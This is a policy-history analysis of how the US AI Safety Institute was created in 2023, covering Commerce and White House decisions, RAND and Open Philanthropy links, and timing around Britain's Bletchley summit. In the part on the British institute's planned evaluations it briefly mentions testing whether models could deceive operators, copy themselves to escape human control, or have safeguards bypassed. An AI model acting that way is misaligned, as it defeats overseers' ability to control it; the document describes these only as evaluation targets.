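### Who decided, and when

Officially, the decision to create the institute was Biden's. The Department of Commerce headed its announcement "At the Direction of President Biden", and NIST wrote in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, that it had launched the institute "at President Biden's direction". In her London announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, Harris credited herself as well, saying that "President Biden and I have established the United States AI Safety Institute".

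None of these statements explains what the direction consisted of, and the order doesn't contain it. Press offices often credit presidents with their administrations' decisions, so the phrase could cover anything from a personal instruction to Biden's approval of a plan that Raimondo or the White House staff had brought him.

Buchanan's account points to the people who worked on the order. He told the Washington AI Network that the institute "came out of the executive order". In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he listed the tasks the White House had assigned under the order and called setting up the institute "probably the most significant one". This is wrong about the order's text, but it may still be a good guide to how the White House saw the matter. If Buchanan and his colleagues thought of the institute as a result of the order, they had probably discussed the two together. Nextgov's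 *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) also described the institute as part of the new responsibilities that the order had given Commerce and NIST.

Kelly should know more than most about the choice, because she worked at the White House National Economic Council before she became director and described herself to CSIS as one of "the driving forces" behind the order. Buchanan called her a "key partner" in it. When Allen asked why she had chosen to have government staff do basic research, she replied that the institute was at NIST, whose scientists had won Nobel Prizes and had done such research throughout its history. She said the combination of research, testing and guidance was part of why the institute was there. Kelly gave the fullest explanation of the choice of NIST of any participant. But she was answering a question about the research programme nine months after the announcement,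 and she didn't say who picked NIST or whether Energy was ever a serious rival.

The other participants said less about the choice of NIST. On the day of the announcement, Raimondo said her department would build on "NIST's long history of developing standards". Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, was "thrilled that NIST is taking on this critical role" and said the institute would bring together industry, civil society and government agencies. Both quotations were for a press release, and they don't show whether NIST had lobbied for the institute or learned about it only a week before. Reed's remarks did not address the choice of NIST. He told reporters that the order was the next step in a strategy "to do everything on all fronts", and when the Department of Commerce later announced more of the institute's leadership, he praised the idea of bringing in outside experts.

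The consortium notice suggests that NIST was using the institute's name by the afternoon of 30 October, and the decision to create a named institute was public two days later. It is not known how much earlier officials made it. Most likely, a small group in the White House and the Commerce Department chose to create the institute while others were finishing the order, and Biden approved it. This is an inference from the notice, Buchanan's remarks and Kelly's double role, and no participant described it in quite those terms in the interviews above.

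### Outside advisers

Several people outside the government influenced the order, and some critics have linked them to everything that followed. The best-documented case is RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for federal agencies. In his letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before the signing, that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

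RAND's role beyond this is less certain. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, but he did not say who Politico's sources were. He added that all six policy recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September appeared in the order six weeks later. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't show who had the ideas first, and officials and advisers who talk to each other often arrive at the same ones.

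If RAND did help write section 4, it helped shape the work that the institute took over, because that section contains both NIST's main duties and the company reporting rule. That would not show that RAND influenced the decision to create the institute, which Cruz did not mention in his letter. The letter also needs some care as a source, because Cruz was a partisan opponent of the order, wrote seven weeks before a presidential election, and relied heavily on press reports.

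He also inaccurately described Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given RAND $16 million for work on risks from advanced AI, as the charitable arm of AI companies. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz had, however, been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Matheny was one of the five members of a trust that oversees the company.

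The Washington Examiner traced another link using documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022, and while there he hired Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Buchanan replied that he had always obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he took instructions only from Biden and his senior staff. The documents are good evidence of how Buchanan got the job, but not that a donor told him what to do, and the newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its example of Buchanan's influence was the control of chip exports to China, and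 it didn't connect him to the institute.

Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023) reported in Fortune that another Politico investigation had found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. People with those views and connections were therefore working in Washington while officials were deciding, but nobody has publicly identified one who proposed the institute or argued for putting it in NIST.

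The government also had an official source of outside advice, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members come from companies, universities and non-profit groups. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) came after the administration had chosen NIST and announced the institute. The committee suggested work for the institute, such as an auditing framework and a "safe harbor" in which companies could share information about things that had gone wrong.

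## Why the institute was announced during the British summit

The British summit explains the date of the American announcement better than events inside NIST do. The executive order gave NIST until July 2024 for most of its work and didn't require a named institute, so nobody needed one by 1 November. But that week Raimondo was due to address ministers and AI executives at Bletchley Park, Harris was due to speak in London, and Sunak, the summit's host, had just promised to set up a British institute. British and American officials gave friendly accounts of why the two announcements came within a week of each other. Some journalists and analysts thought the Americans had drawn attention away from Sunak, perhaps deliberately.

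### Britain's taskforce

Britain had a head start of several months. In April 2023, Sunak and Donelan announced a team that was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2023), and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had an initial £100 million and three jobs: researching the safety of advanced models, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

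The chair, a technology investor named Ian Hogarth, had to hire almost from scratch. In a progress report for the AI Safety Institute (2024), he recalled that Donelan's department had just one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The team published its first progress report, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that September. In it, the team called itself "a start-up inside government", much as Elizabeth Kelly would describe the American institute in July 2024. The team also argued that a neutral third party had to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework".

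Hogarth (2023) reported that by 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, the research team had tripled its capacity. Its members had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research, and 11 outside organisations were working with it on subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour in models. The team planned to show its research on the first day of the summit.

The White House had known about the summit from the beginning. Sunak asked for Biden's support when he visited Washington in June, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). ITPro Today quoted him saying that he and Biden had "agreed to work together on AI safety".

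### Sunak's promise and the idea of a hub

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he objected that only the companies developing AI were testing whether it was safe. He said they didn't always understand what their models might become able to do, and were competing to build the best ones quickly. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he didn't want to regulate yet, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't fully understand. The government would therefore learn to test the models first, and would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to do so.

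This argument is close to the one Anthropic had made to Congress in April, that regulators need someone to measure AI systems before they can write good rules. The British version put more emphasis on international cooperation. Sunak said that AI "does not respect borders" and that his ultimate goal was for countries to work together to ensure systems were safe before release. Britain would share its institute's work with the world. He also proposed an international panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science.

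In the UK Government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak said that the British institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety", and Donelan called it "an international standard bearer".

Britain planned a national institute that other governments could work with while remaining free to build their own. The government's launch documents don't set out a shared budget, membership rules or any way for other countries to direct the work. It isn't obvious what a hub would have done for other governments. At most, Britain would have tested new models on everyone's behalf and shared the results. That would have been attractive in 2023, when few people knew how to run such tests and companies didn't want to repeat them for every country.

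Sunak argued for British leadership largely on the grounds that the leading companies had, "uniquely in the world", already trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. This was somewhat premature. Six days later the Politico reporters Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt wrote that the taskforce was "in talks" with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI about access. (Their article is reposted in *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024) by the Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group that supported Harris.) The companies had pledged access earlier in the year, and the taskforce was presumably still negotiating what that meant in practice.

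### From 26 October to 2 November

Harris confirmed on the day of Sunak's speech that she would attend the summit. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, described a "turbulent" run-up in which Britain had struggled to get world leaders to commit. Ursula von der Leyen had still not confirmed.

Biden signed the order on Monday 30 October. That same week, the G7 announced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The Commerce Department said Raimondo had helped shape the code. When the summit opened at Bletchley Park on Wednesday, there was already a good deal of AI policy news unrelated to it.

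Raimondo announced the American institute in a speech at the summit that day and, as Sandle and Shepardson reported, promised that it would form a formal partnership with its British counterpart. The two governments signed that agreement the following year. An early commentary, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), stated that Britain and the United States had already signed bilateral agreements, but in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, from the 2024 signing, Raimondo recalled only a commitment to establish the partnership.

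Harris spoke about 50 miles away, at the American embassy. According to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), the notes that a journalist following her sent to the rest of the press, she reached the podium at 1:44 p.m. and finished at 1:59. Her audience of around 250 people included the former British prime minister Theresa May, and the White House streamed the speech live.

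Raimondo probably spoke before Harris. A repost of Sandle and Shepardson's article is time-stamped 7:20 a.m. on 1 November. If that is US Eastern time, the news was out by 11:20 a.m. in London, more than two hours before Harris began. London was four hours ahead instead of the usual five because British clocks had gone back the previous weekend and American ones had not. NIST's invitation to join the consortium went on public view at 8:45 a.m. in Washington, or 12:45 p.m. in London, about an hour before Harris spoke. Politico apparently had the story before either of them, since it claimed to have been the first to report it.

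That evening Harris went to Downing Street, where Sunak told her that her speech had been "incredibly significant". They had dinner with their spouses. On 2 November she went to Bletchley Park and sat to Sunak's right at a round table with about half a dozen other leaders. According to pool reports collected by the American Presidency Project (2023), in the part that journalists could watch, Sunak praised the American initiatives and Harris did not speak.

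Sunak launched the British institute the same day. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan described the move as a transition of the taskforce "into a more permanent structure". Britain announced its institute before the Americans announced theirs, but formally launched it the day after the American announcement. The British government went on calling its institute the world's first, which was fair because it already had a team at work, while the Commerce Department had written only that it "will establish" the American one.

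### The declaration and the testing agreement

The summit produced two main agreements between governments, and they bear on whether a British hub was ever likely.

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) came out on the first day of the summit. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised national policies that would include testing tools and "relevant public sector capability", but accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. A signatory could set up its own testing body, rely on someone else's, or do very little.

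China signed the declaration but did not join the testing agreement of 2 November, although its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended closed-door meetings of government leaders that day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. The governments planned to invest in public testing capability, share methods and lend each other staff. The commitments were voluntary and heavily qualified with phrases such as "where possible" and "as appropriate".

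In one clause, governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under their own laws and with other governments' help where appropriate. They would share the results with countries where companies planned to deploy a model, if they could do so safely. Most of the leading companies were American, so most of the testing would fall to the United States under this arrangement. Britain kept the right to protect its citizens from models that companies deployed there, and its institute would help other countries build "their own capability". The British institute would therefore be a hub in the weaker sense of a centre that helps other testers, which was compatible with an American institute announced the day before.

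The text shows that by the end of the summit Britain had agreed to a system in which the United States was expected to do a lot of its own testing. It doesn't prove that the Americans insisted on this clause. Any government with a large AI company would have wanted it, possibly including Britain, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

### The two institutes at launch

The two bodies had nearly the same name and were not regulators. Otherwise they were at very different stages.

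| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Starting point | A working taskforce, renamed and made permanent | A plan to establish an institute |
| Money | £100 million initially for the taskforce, then yearly funding for the rest of the decade if still needed | No figure announced |
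| People | The taskforce's researchers, its chair and its advisory board | No head or staff announced |
| Access to models | Voluntary pledges from leading companies | None announced, though the order required some companies to report to the Commerce Department |
| Computing power | Priority use of a national network for AI research | None announced |

The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out three functions for the British institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Its first evaluations would test whether a model could help people cause harm, for example with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and would look at harms to society such as bias and manipulation. They would also test how easily an attacker could get past a system's safeguards, and whether a model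 had abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The government acknowledged that an evaluation might fail to find the limits of what a model could do. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The immediate goal was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, which companies were expected to release in 2024.

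Sunak's claim that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country may well have been true, but the funding figures for the taskforce and the institute aren't enough to check it. The £100 million was the taskforce's initial budget, not a yearly sum, and only part of the taskforce's work was on safety. Its work on public services and on Britain's AI capabilities stayed in the department when the institute took over the safety research. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, but it didn't give the amount, and the institute had to show that it still needed the money.

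Biden's order required companies to give the government information, but its reporting rule didn't require them to let government scientists try their models. Politico compared the American approach favourably with Britain's because the order's requirements were binding, while companies were cooperating with Britain voluntarily. Britain was asking for access to the models, which was more useful, but had no power to require it. Its pledges also needed renewing, because companies had made them to the taskforce, and the government wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

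Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that the companies had agreed by 2 November to deepen that access. A week later, the government told Parliament that companies at the summit had committed to let the UK institute test their frontier models before release and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

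Officials probably chose 1 November for some reason other than the institute's progress, because the institute was far from ready. NIST had prepared at least the consortium notice, but the institute had no director until February 2024, and when NIST reported Elizabeth Kelly's appointment, it wrote that the institute "will be established". The early announcement was not scandalous, since governments often announce bodies before funding them and the order was two days old.

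### How far the two governments planned it together

A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed Britain about their institute months earlier and that the announcement had been planned to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements.

The consortium notice shows only that NIST was probably using the name by 30 October. If the British official was right that the warning came "months" earlier, that would put the idea in around the summer of 2023, while the order was still being prepared, and would mean that the institute was left out of the order deliberately, or at least knowingly.

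These accounts call for caution, though, because both officials were anonymous and Bloomberg noted that the two governments "were quick to damp down any sense of tension". Downing Street would have looked foolish if it had learned of the American plan at the last minute, so a British official had an incentive to deny it. An official could also have used "months" loosely, to describe a September conversation about some kind of American testing body with no name or date.

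The public statements suggest some coordination between the two governments. The Commerce Department's announcement named the British institute as a partner. The next day's British press release included a statement from Raimondo welcoming the British institute and saying that the two would work "in lockstep", a word she had also used in the US release. Officials must have exchanged at least this text, but that could have taken as little as an afternoon.

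Sunak went further in his closing speech, saying that the testing agreement was possible because of "the decision that I have taken – along with Vice President Kamala Harris" to establish the two institutes. Taken literally, this would make the institutes a joint project. That doesn't fit well with his speech a week earlier, in which he announced the British institute without mentioning an American one, or with Harris's account, in which she and Biden had established the American institute. Most likely he was being a gracious host. It was also in his interest to present the American institute as part of what the summit had achieved.

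Planning of this kind explains the date fairly well, but not why the United States wanted a new institute. Singapore agreed to a testing partnership with Britain the same week and assigned the work to an existing agency, its Infocomm Media Development Authority. The United States could have made NIST Britain's partner in the same way.

### American leadership

Bloomberg attributed the timing to the United States being "reluctant to cede much of a leadership role" to Britain. It noted that Sunak had wanted Britain to lead global efforts on AI safety, and that Raimondo announced an American institute at his own summit while Harris drew more press attention with a speech elsewhere. Anand Menon, who directs the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive".

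White House officials were fairly open about wanting to lead. Their background note, given to reporters half an hour before the speech and forwarded by Bilbassy-Charters, said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present what the United States was doing at home as a model for the world. Harris's aides told Politico that she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. One White House official put it more casually, saying, "You're picking up what we're putting down." Daniels and Manancourt called the speech "a raw show of U.S. power".

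This is good evidence about Harris's speech and the order, but weaker evidence about the institute, because none of these officials said they had created it to stop Britain from leading. Bloomberg also quoted Raimondo as telling the summit that "we will compete as nations". That sounds like a challenge to Britain, but she said it alongside a call for countries to find global solutions to global problems, and she promised a formal partnership with Britain the same day.

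The Americans also had practical reasons to want their own testers, such as a reluctance to share weapons secrets, that would have applied whatever they thought of British leadership. Politico hinted at this when it wondered how the two institutes would collaborate, given Washington's nervousness about national security. These reasons are hard to separate from a wish to lead, because a government that insists on testing its own companies' models will have a great deal of influence over how everyone tests.

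The difference in scale between the two countries' AI industries made British leadership unlikely in any case. Bloomberg cited Stanford University figures showing that Britain's AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American total. After the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) that Washington's "assertive positioning" beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight, and that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" its hopes of leading. He still judged the summit a success, because two weeks earlier the package of agreements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

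Sunak denied that the Americans had upstaged him. Asked on Politico's podcast about claims that the executive order had stolen his thunder, he replied, "I think actually the opposite." He said he was "really pleased" that the United States had chosen that moment for the order and for Harris's speech. At his closing press conference, he called it "a very welcome development" that countries like the United States were creating a safety institute, and said he had wanted close cooperation from the summit. A source in his office had already dismissed the same worry about Harris's speech, telling reporters "It's all part of it", according to LBC's *Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*.

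The prime minister could hardly have complained in public about his most important guest, so his denial is weak evidence of how he felt. But he had a reasonable point. The summit ended with the United States promising to test AI models, which Britain wanted, even if Britain would no longer be the only government testing them.

### Something to announce

Harris's aides had another explanation for the rush of American announcements. They often say she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips, and several officials told Politico that she had pushed the administration to have a finished order and other news ready for her to take to London.

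One official said that in June Harris had asked White House colleagues for a timeline for getting the order done "as fast as possible". Even if this is true, it doesn't show that she was thinking about the summit. Sunak had only just announced his plans in June, and Harris did not confirm her attendance until 26 October. She may simply have wanted the order finished. Her staff also had an interest in telling reporters that she had got things moving.

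The account that Harris wanted announcements for the trip itself is more persuasive because it fits the events better. The order came out two days before the speech. Shortly before she spoke, White House officials told reporters to expect "a series of new U.S. initiatives", and the institute was one of several. According to the pool report, Harris also announced that 30 countries had joined an American-led commitment on the responsible military use of AI, that civil society groups had committed $200 million, and that the government would set up a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. An office preparing such a list would have asked departments what they had ready or nearly ready. The institute, which Commerce was already planning, would have been an obvious choice, and it suited an audience interested in AI safety better than anything else on the list.

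The timing of the summit would also explain why officials announced the institute without a budget or a director. For a speech, they needed only a name, a host agency and a purpose, and they had all three. The Commerce Department then had to build the institute that Raimondo and Harris had promised, though Congress had not yet funded it.

The summit doesn't explain why officials had an institute to announce rather than, say, a new set of NIST guidelines. It could have prompted them to announce a plan, and perhaps to hurry it, but someone in Washington had to have the plan first. It seems more likely that the Americans already knew what Britain was going to do and had settled on a matching name than that they got the idea or the name from Sunak's announcement on Thursday 26 October. NIST had probably sent its notice to the Federal Register by the afternoon of Monday 30 October, two working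 days later, which would have left them very little time.

### Harris's public role and politics at home

Harris had been one of the administration's main voices on AI since the spring, and in July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss its risks. The trip to London gave her a chance to look like a national leader on the subject. After the speech, the White House sent out *VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI*, a release with links to news coverage, and noted that this was her 14th foreign trip as vice president. Bloomberg reported that her team was pleased with the attention.

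Harris's message also suited an audience at home. Downing Street had concentrated on extreme dangers, including the possibility that people might lose control of AI. Harris said that harms already happening, such as bias and discrimination, could feel existential to the people who suffered them. White House officials told Politico that she had included this deliberately. It was a mild criticism of the summit and, a year before a presidential election, what many of the Democratic Party's allies in civil rights groups and unions wanted to hear. The two governments differed less than the speeches suggest, since the British institute's plans also covered bias and discrimination.

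But domestic politics explains the speech better than it explains the institute. If the White House had created the institute mainly to raise Harris's profile, it would have been strange to let Raimondo announce it first, in front of the AI executives. The institute took up little of Harris's 15-minute speech, and few American voters probably had strong feelings about NIST. The article that the Tech Oversight Project reposted when Harris ran for president in July 2024 focuses on the speech and the order, and mentions the institute only in passing.

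Politics is more likely to have affected the choice of setting. Harris could have saved her remarks for the summit, but there she would have been one leader among many and had to fit Sunak's programme. At the embassy she had American flags, a friendly audience, a live broadcast and the day's headlines to herself. Her speech drew some attention away from the summit, but she still attended it the next day.

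Sunak had more at stake that week than she did. His party was far behind in the polls and had to face an election by January 2025. In Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, said Sunak "needed this AI summit to project success at home". The Americans' announcements made that harder, though perhaps not by much. Gill, who thought the summit had gone well, doubted that many British voters would notice it.

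## How the institute's purpose was first described

American officials described the new institute four times on 1 November 2023. Gina Raimondo told the ministers and AI executives at Bletchley Park about it, and Kamala Harris gave it one sentence in her speech at the American embassy in London. The Commerce Department and the White House each published a written account. The four descriptions overlap a good deal, but Raimondo's suggested a body that would study the dangers of the most powerful models, while the White House's suggested that it would also help regulators deal with biased algorithms.

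For a while, people who wanted to know what the institute would do had little more than a few paragraphs to work from.

### The four texts

In its press release, the Department of Commerce promised that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and standards for authenticating AI-generated content so that people could tell where a picture or recording came from. The institute would also provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and "address known impacts". The department described the institute's work as AI safety and trust in general, "particularly" evaluating the most advanced models, which seems to give it a broad remit with those evaluations as a priority.

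The White House fact sheet gave the institute two sorts of work. It would produce guidelines and tools for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and carry out evaluations itself. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on issues such as:

- authenticating human-made content;
- watermarking AI-generated content;
- algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions unfairly disadvantage people because of, for example, their race or sex;
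- transparency;
- AI that protects people's privacy.

On a strict reading of this list, the institute would test models itself for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, but would only advise other agencies about discrimination. The White House probably didn't intend such a sharp division, since it also wrote that the institute's evaluations would "identify and mitigate AI risk", without saying which risks.

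In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said the institute would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". "For public use" could describe either the models or the standards. She didn't single out frontier models, and she said nothing else about the institute's work.

She also discussed the word "safety", beginning with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons, which she said could endanger the existence of humanity and demanded global action. She then described people whom AI was already harming: an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images), and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. After each example, she asked whether the harm was not existential for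 that person or their family. She also asked whether it was not existential for democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction.

Harris concluded that to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable. The excerpts her office sent reporters beforehand presented this as a flat statement. At the podium she added "I offer that", which made it sound more like a proposal. The White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, released afterwards, left out this qualifier and said that she "defined AI safety".

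Raimondo told the summit that it had met to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which could arise if people misused the systems or if the systems did not operate as intended. She said the institute would help develop standards and provide testing environments for "known risks and emerging risks at the frontier", and that its consortium would advance the institute's "frontier AI safety mission". She did not mention discrimination, privacy, disinformation or the authentication of AI-generated content, although authentication was one of the three promises in her department's press release.

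These are her remarks as prepared, and she seems to have changed them slightly when she spoke. For example, the line Bloomberg quoted about competing "as nations" is worded differently in the prepared text. She may have added something about other harms, but her department chose to publish the prepared version.

| | Commerce press release | White House fact sheet | Harris's speech | Raimondo's remarks |
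|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | "Emerging" risks and "known impacts", with no examples | Dangerous capabilities; algorithmic discrimination; problems of authenticity, transparency and privacy | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, faulty health-care decisions, deepfake abuse, wrongful imprisonment, disinformation | Misuse; systems that don't operate as intended |
| Models covered | AI models in general, "particularly" the most advanced | No limit stated | AI models "for public use" | Models "at the frontier" |
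| Outputs promised | Standards for safety, security and testing; standards for authenticating content; testing environments | Guidelines, tools, benchmarks and best practices; evaluations, including red-teaming; technical guidance | Standards for testing the safety of models | Standards for safety, security and testing; testing environments; a consortium |
| Who would use the outputs | Researchers, for the testing environments | Regulators considering new rules or enforcement | Not stated | Not stated |
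| Partners abroad | Similar institutes in allied and partner nations, including Britain's | Peer institutions, including Britain's | None named for the institute | The British institute, through a formal partnership |

The risks in Harris's column come from her whole speech. She didn't say which of them, if any, the institute would work on.

The accounts also differ on whom the institute was meant to serve. The Commerce Department meant it for researchers and the White House for regulators. The next day, NIST adviser Jacob Taylor added industry, saying in a press release inviting organisations to join the consortium that the agency was "responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products" (NIST, 2023). An institute could serve all three, but a regulator needs a test that will stand up if a company challenges it, while a researcher may be happy with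 an experimental one.

### The background note

In the background note that Bilbassy-Charters forwarded, a White House official whom reporters could not name listed three goals for Harris's speech. The first was to define AI safety and urge other countries to address the full range of risks.

The unnamed official said "many voices" in the debate believed that governments and companies should have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks or bioweapons. The United States agreed that these risks were profound, but Harris was arguing in Britain that harms such as bias, discrimination and disinformation also needed action. The official said Harris often asked "existential to whom?" and wanted people to ask whose biases went into the code, who suffered the worst harms and who had been given a say.

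The note didn't identify the "many voices". The British summit was the obvious target, since its organisers had chosen frontier AI as its subject. Politico's reporters took the speech that way, calling it "a gentle rebuke" to Sunak in an article reposted in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). The official may also have had in mind the AI executives and researchers who had spent much of 2023 warning about extinction.

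The note doesn't mention the institute. It refers to Biden's order and the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights by name, and then to "other new steps". Harris's office presented her definition as a message to other governments, and nothing in the note suggests she meant it as an instruction to NIST. But people were bound to connect her definition of AI safety with the institute, because she announced the institute in the same speech.

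Some members of Congress had asked Harris for a definition like this. On 31 October, Markey, Jacobs and 21 other Democrats urged her in a letter to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit (Markey and Jacobs 2023). They called global security risks an important priority but wanted her to stress how algorithms affected people's access to housing, credit, jobs and education, and their treatment in the criminal justice system. The letter probably came too late to change the speech much, and the official's note suggests that she already held this view.

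### One mission or two

The simplest explanation for the differences is that there was one broad mission and officials emphasized the parts their audiences cared about. The four texts don't contradict one another. Raimondo was speaking at a summit about frontier AI, and the two sources of danger she named, intentional misuse and unintended problems in controlling AI, closely match those in the Bletchley Declaration, which the governments there agreed to that day. Harris was speaking to a mixed audience that included civil society groups, and the foundation money she announced was meant for protecting workers' rights, preventing discrimination and similar aims.

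A measurement agency also has less need than a regulator to choose between kinds of harm. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or whether it recommends worse jobs to women requires an agreed test, a way of estimating its errors, and results that another laboratory can reproduce. NIST had experience with both kinds of harm. Its AI Risk Management Framework treats safety, privacy and fairness as characteristics of trustworthy AI. In 2019, NIST reported that many facial recognition programs produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, a problem very close to Harris's example of the young father.

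The other explanation is that officials disagreed about the institute's focus and announced it without settling the matter. They could all accept a long list of subjects and still disagree about which should come first. A new office with few staff has to set priorities, and the Commerce Department's "particularly" does this while Harris's "full spectrum" doesn't. The emphasis also differed by department, with both Commerce texts stressing the most advanced models and both White House texts giving plenty of space to discrimination and false content. Harris's office knew about the dispute, because it told reporters which view she was answering.

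The two kinds of work can also require different organisations. Testers can check a model for dangerous biological knowledge in a laboratory before its release if they have access to the model, enough computing power and a few biologists with security clearances. Investigators need a health insurer's records to find out why it wrongly cuts people off, and they need to know how its staff use the algorithm's output. The algorithm may be so simple that a frontier laboratory would have nothing useful to contribute.

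### What the order supports

The Commerce Department's wording best matches Biden's order, which the institute was supposed to help carry out. Most of NIST's assignments in section 4.1(a) of the order cover AI broadly, with extra emphasis on dual-use foundation models and harmful capabilities.

The order also supports part of what Harris said. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, covers non-consensual intimate images of real people, so NIST was already helping with work that applied to the woman in her speech. The rules on labelling AI-generated material also relate to her worry about disinformation.

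Harris's other two examples fell mostly to other departments. Section 7, on equity and civil rights, required the Justice Department to report on AI in the criminal justice system, and assigned work on discrimination in labour, housing and public benefits to the departments responsible for those fields. Section 8 required the health department to set up a safety programme for AI in health care, which was the source of the hospital reporting scheme Harris announced. The White House's promise that the institute would write guidance on algorithmic discrimination therefore went further than most of what the order required of NIST, though NIST did have to produce tools for federal agencies whose own use of AI affected people's rights.

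The order covers "safety and security" in section 4 and "equity and civil rights" in section 7. Two days after Biden signed it, Harris put both under "safety". Her definition was broader than the order's use of the word, so she can't simply have been summarising the order.

NIST had already combined the two emphases in its Federal Register notice about the consortium, which it had probably submitted by 30 October. The notice's summary repeats the word "particularly" from the Commerce press release, this time before "the most advanced AI systems". NIST also wrote that keeping the public safe required "a broad human-centered focus". It wanted members with expertise in red-teaming, but also in fairness, economics and psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities). One of the consortium's nine tasks was to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology",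 including how people make sense of AI.

NIST used both emphases in the notice, for the same readers, which makes it harder to argue that officials sounded different only because they had different audiences. The notice is better evidence that NIST saw the job as broad from the start. It doesn't show how NIST would have divided its staff among the nine tasks.

### The workshop of 17 November

NIST had a chance to clear this up at the institute's first workshop, a half-day meeting for organisations interested in the consortium. The agenda, NIST's *A USAISI Workshop* (2023), lists the opening speakers as deputy commerce secretary Don Graves, NIST director Laurie Locascio, and NIST advisers Elham Tabassi and Taylor. The panel that followed included Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and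 a dean from Carnegie Mellon University. None of the panellists came from a company building frontier models or a group campaigning about extinction.

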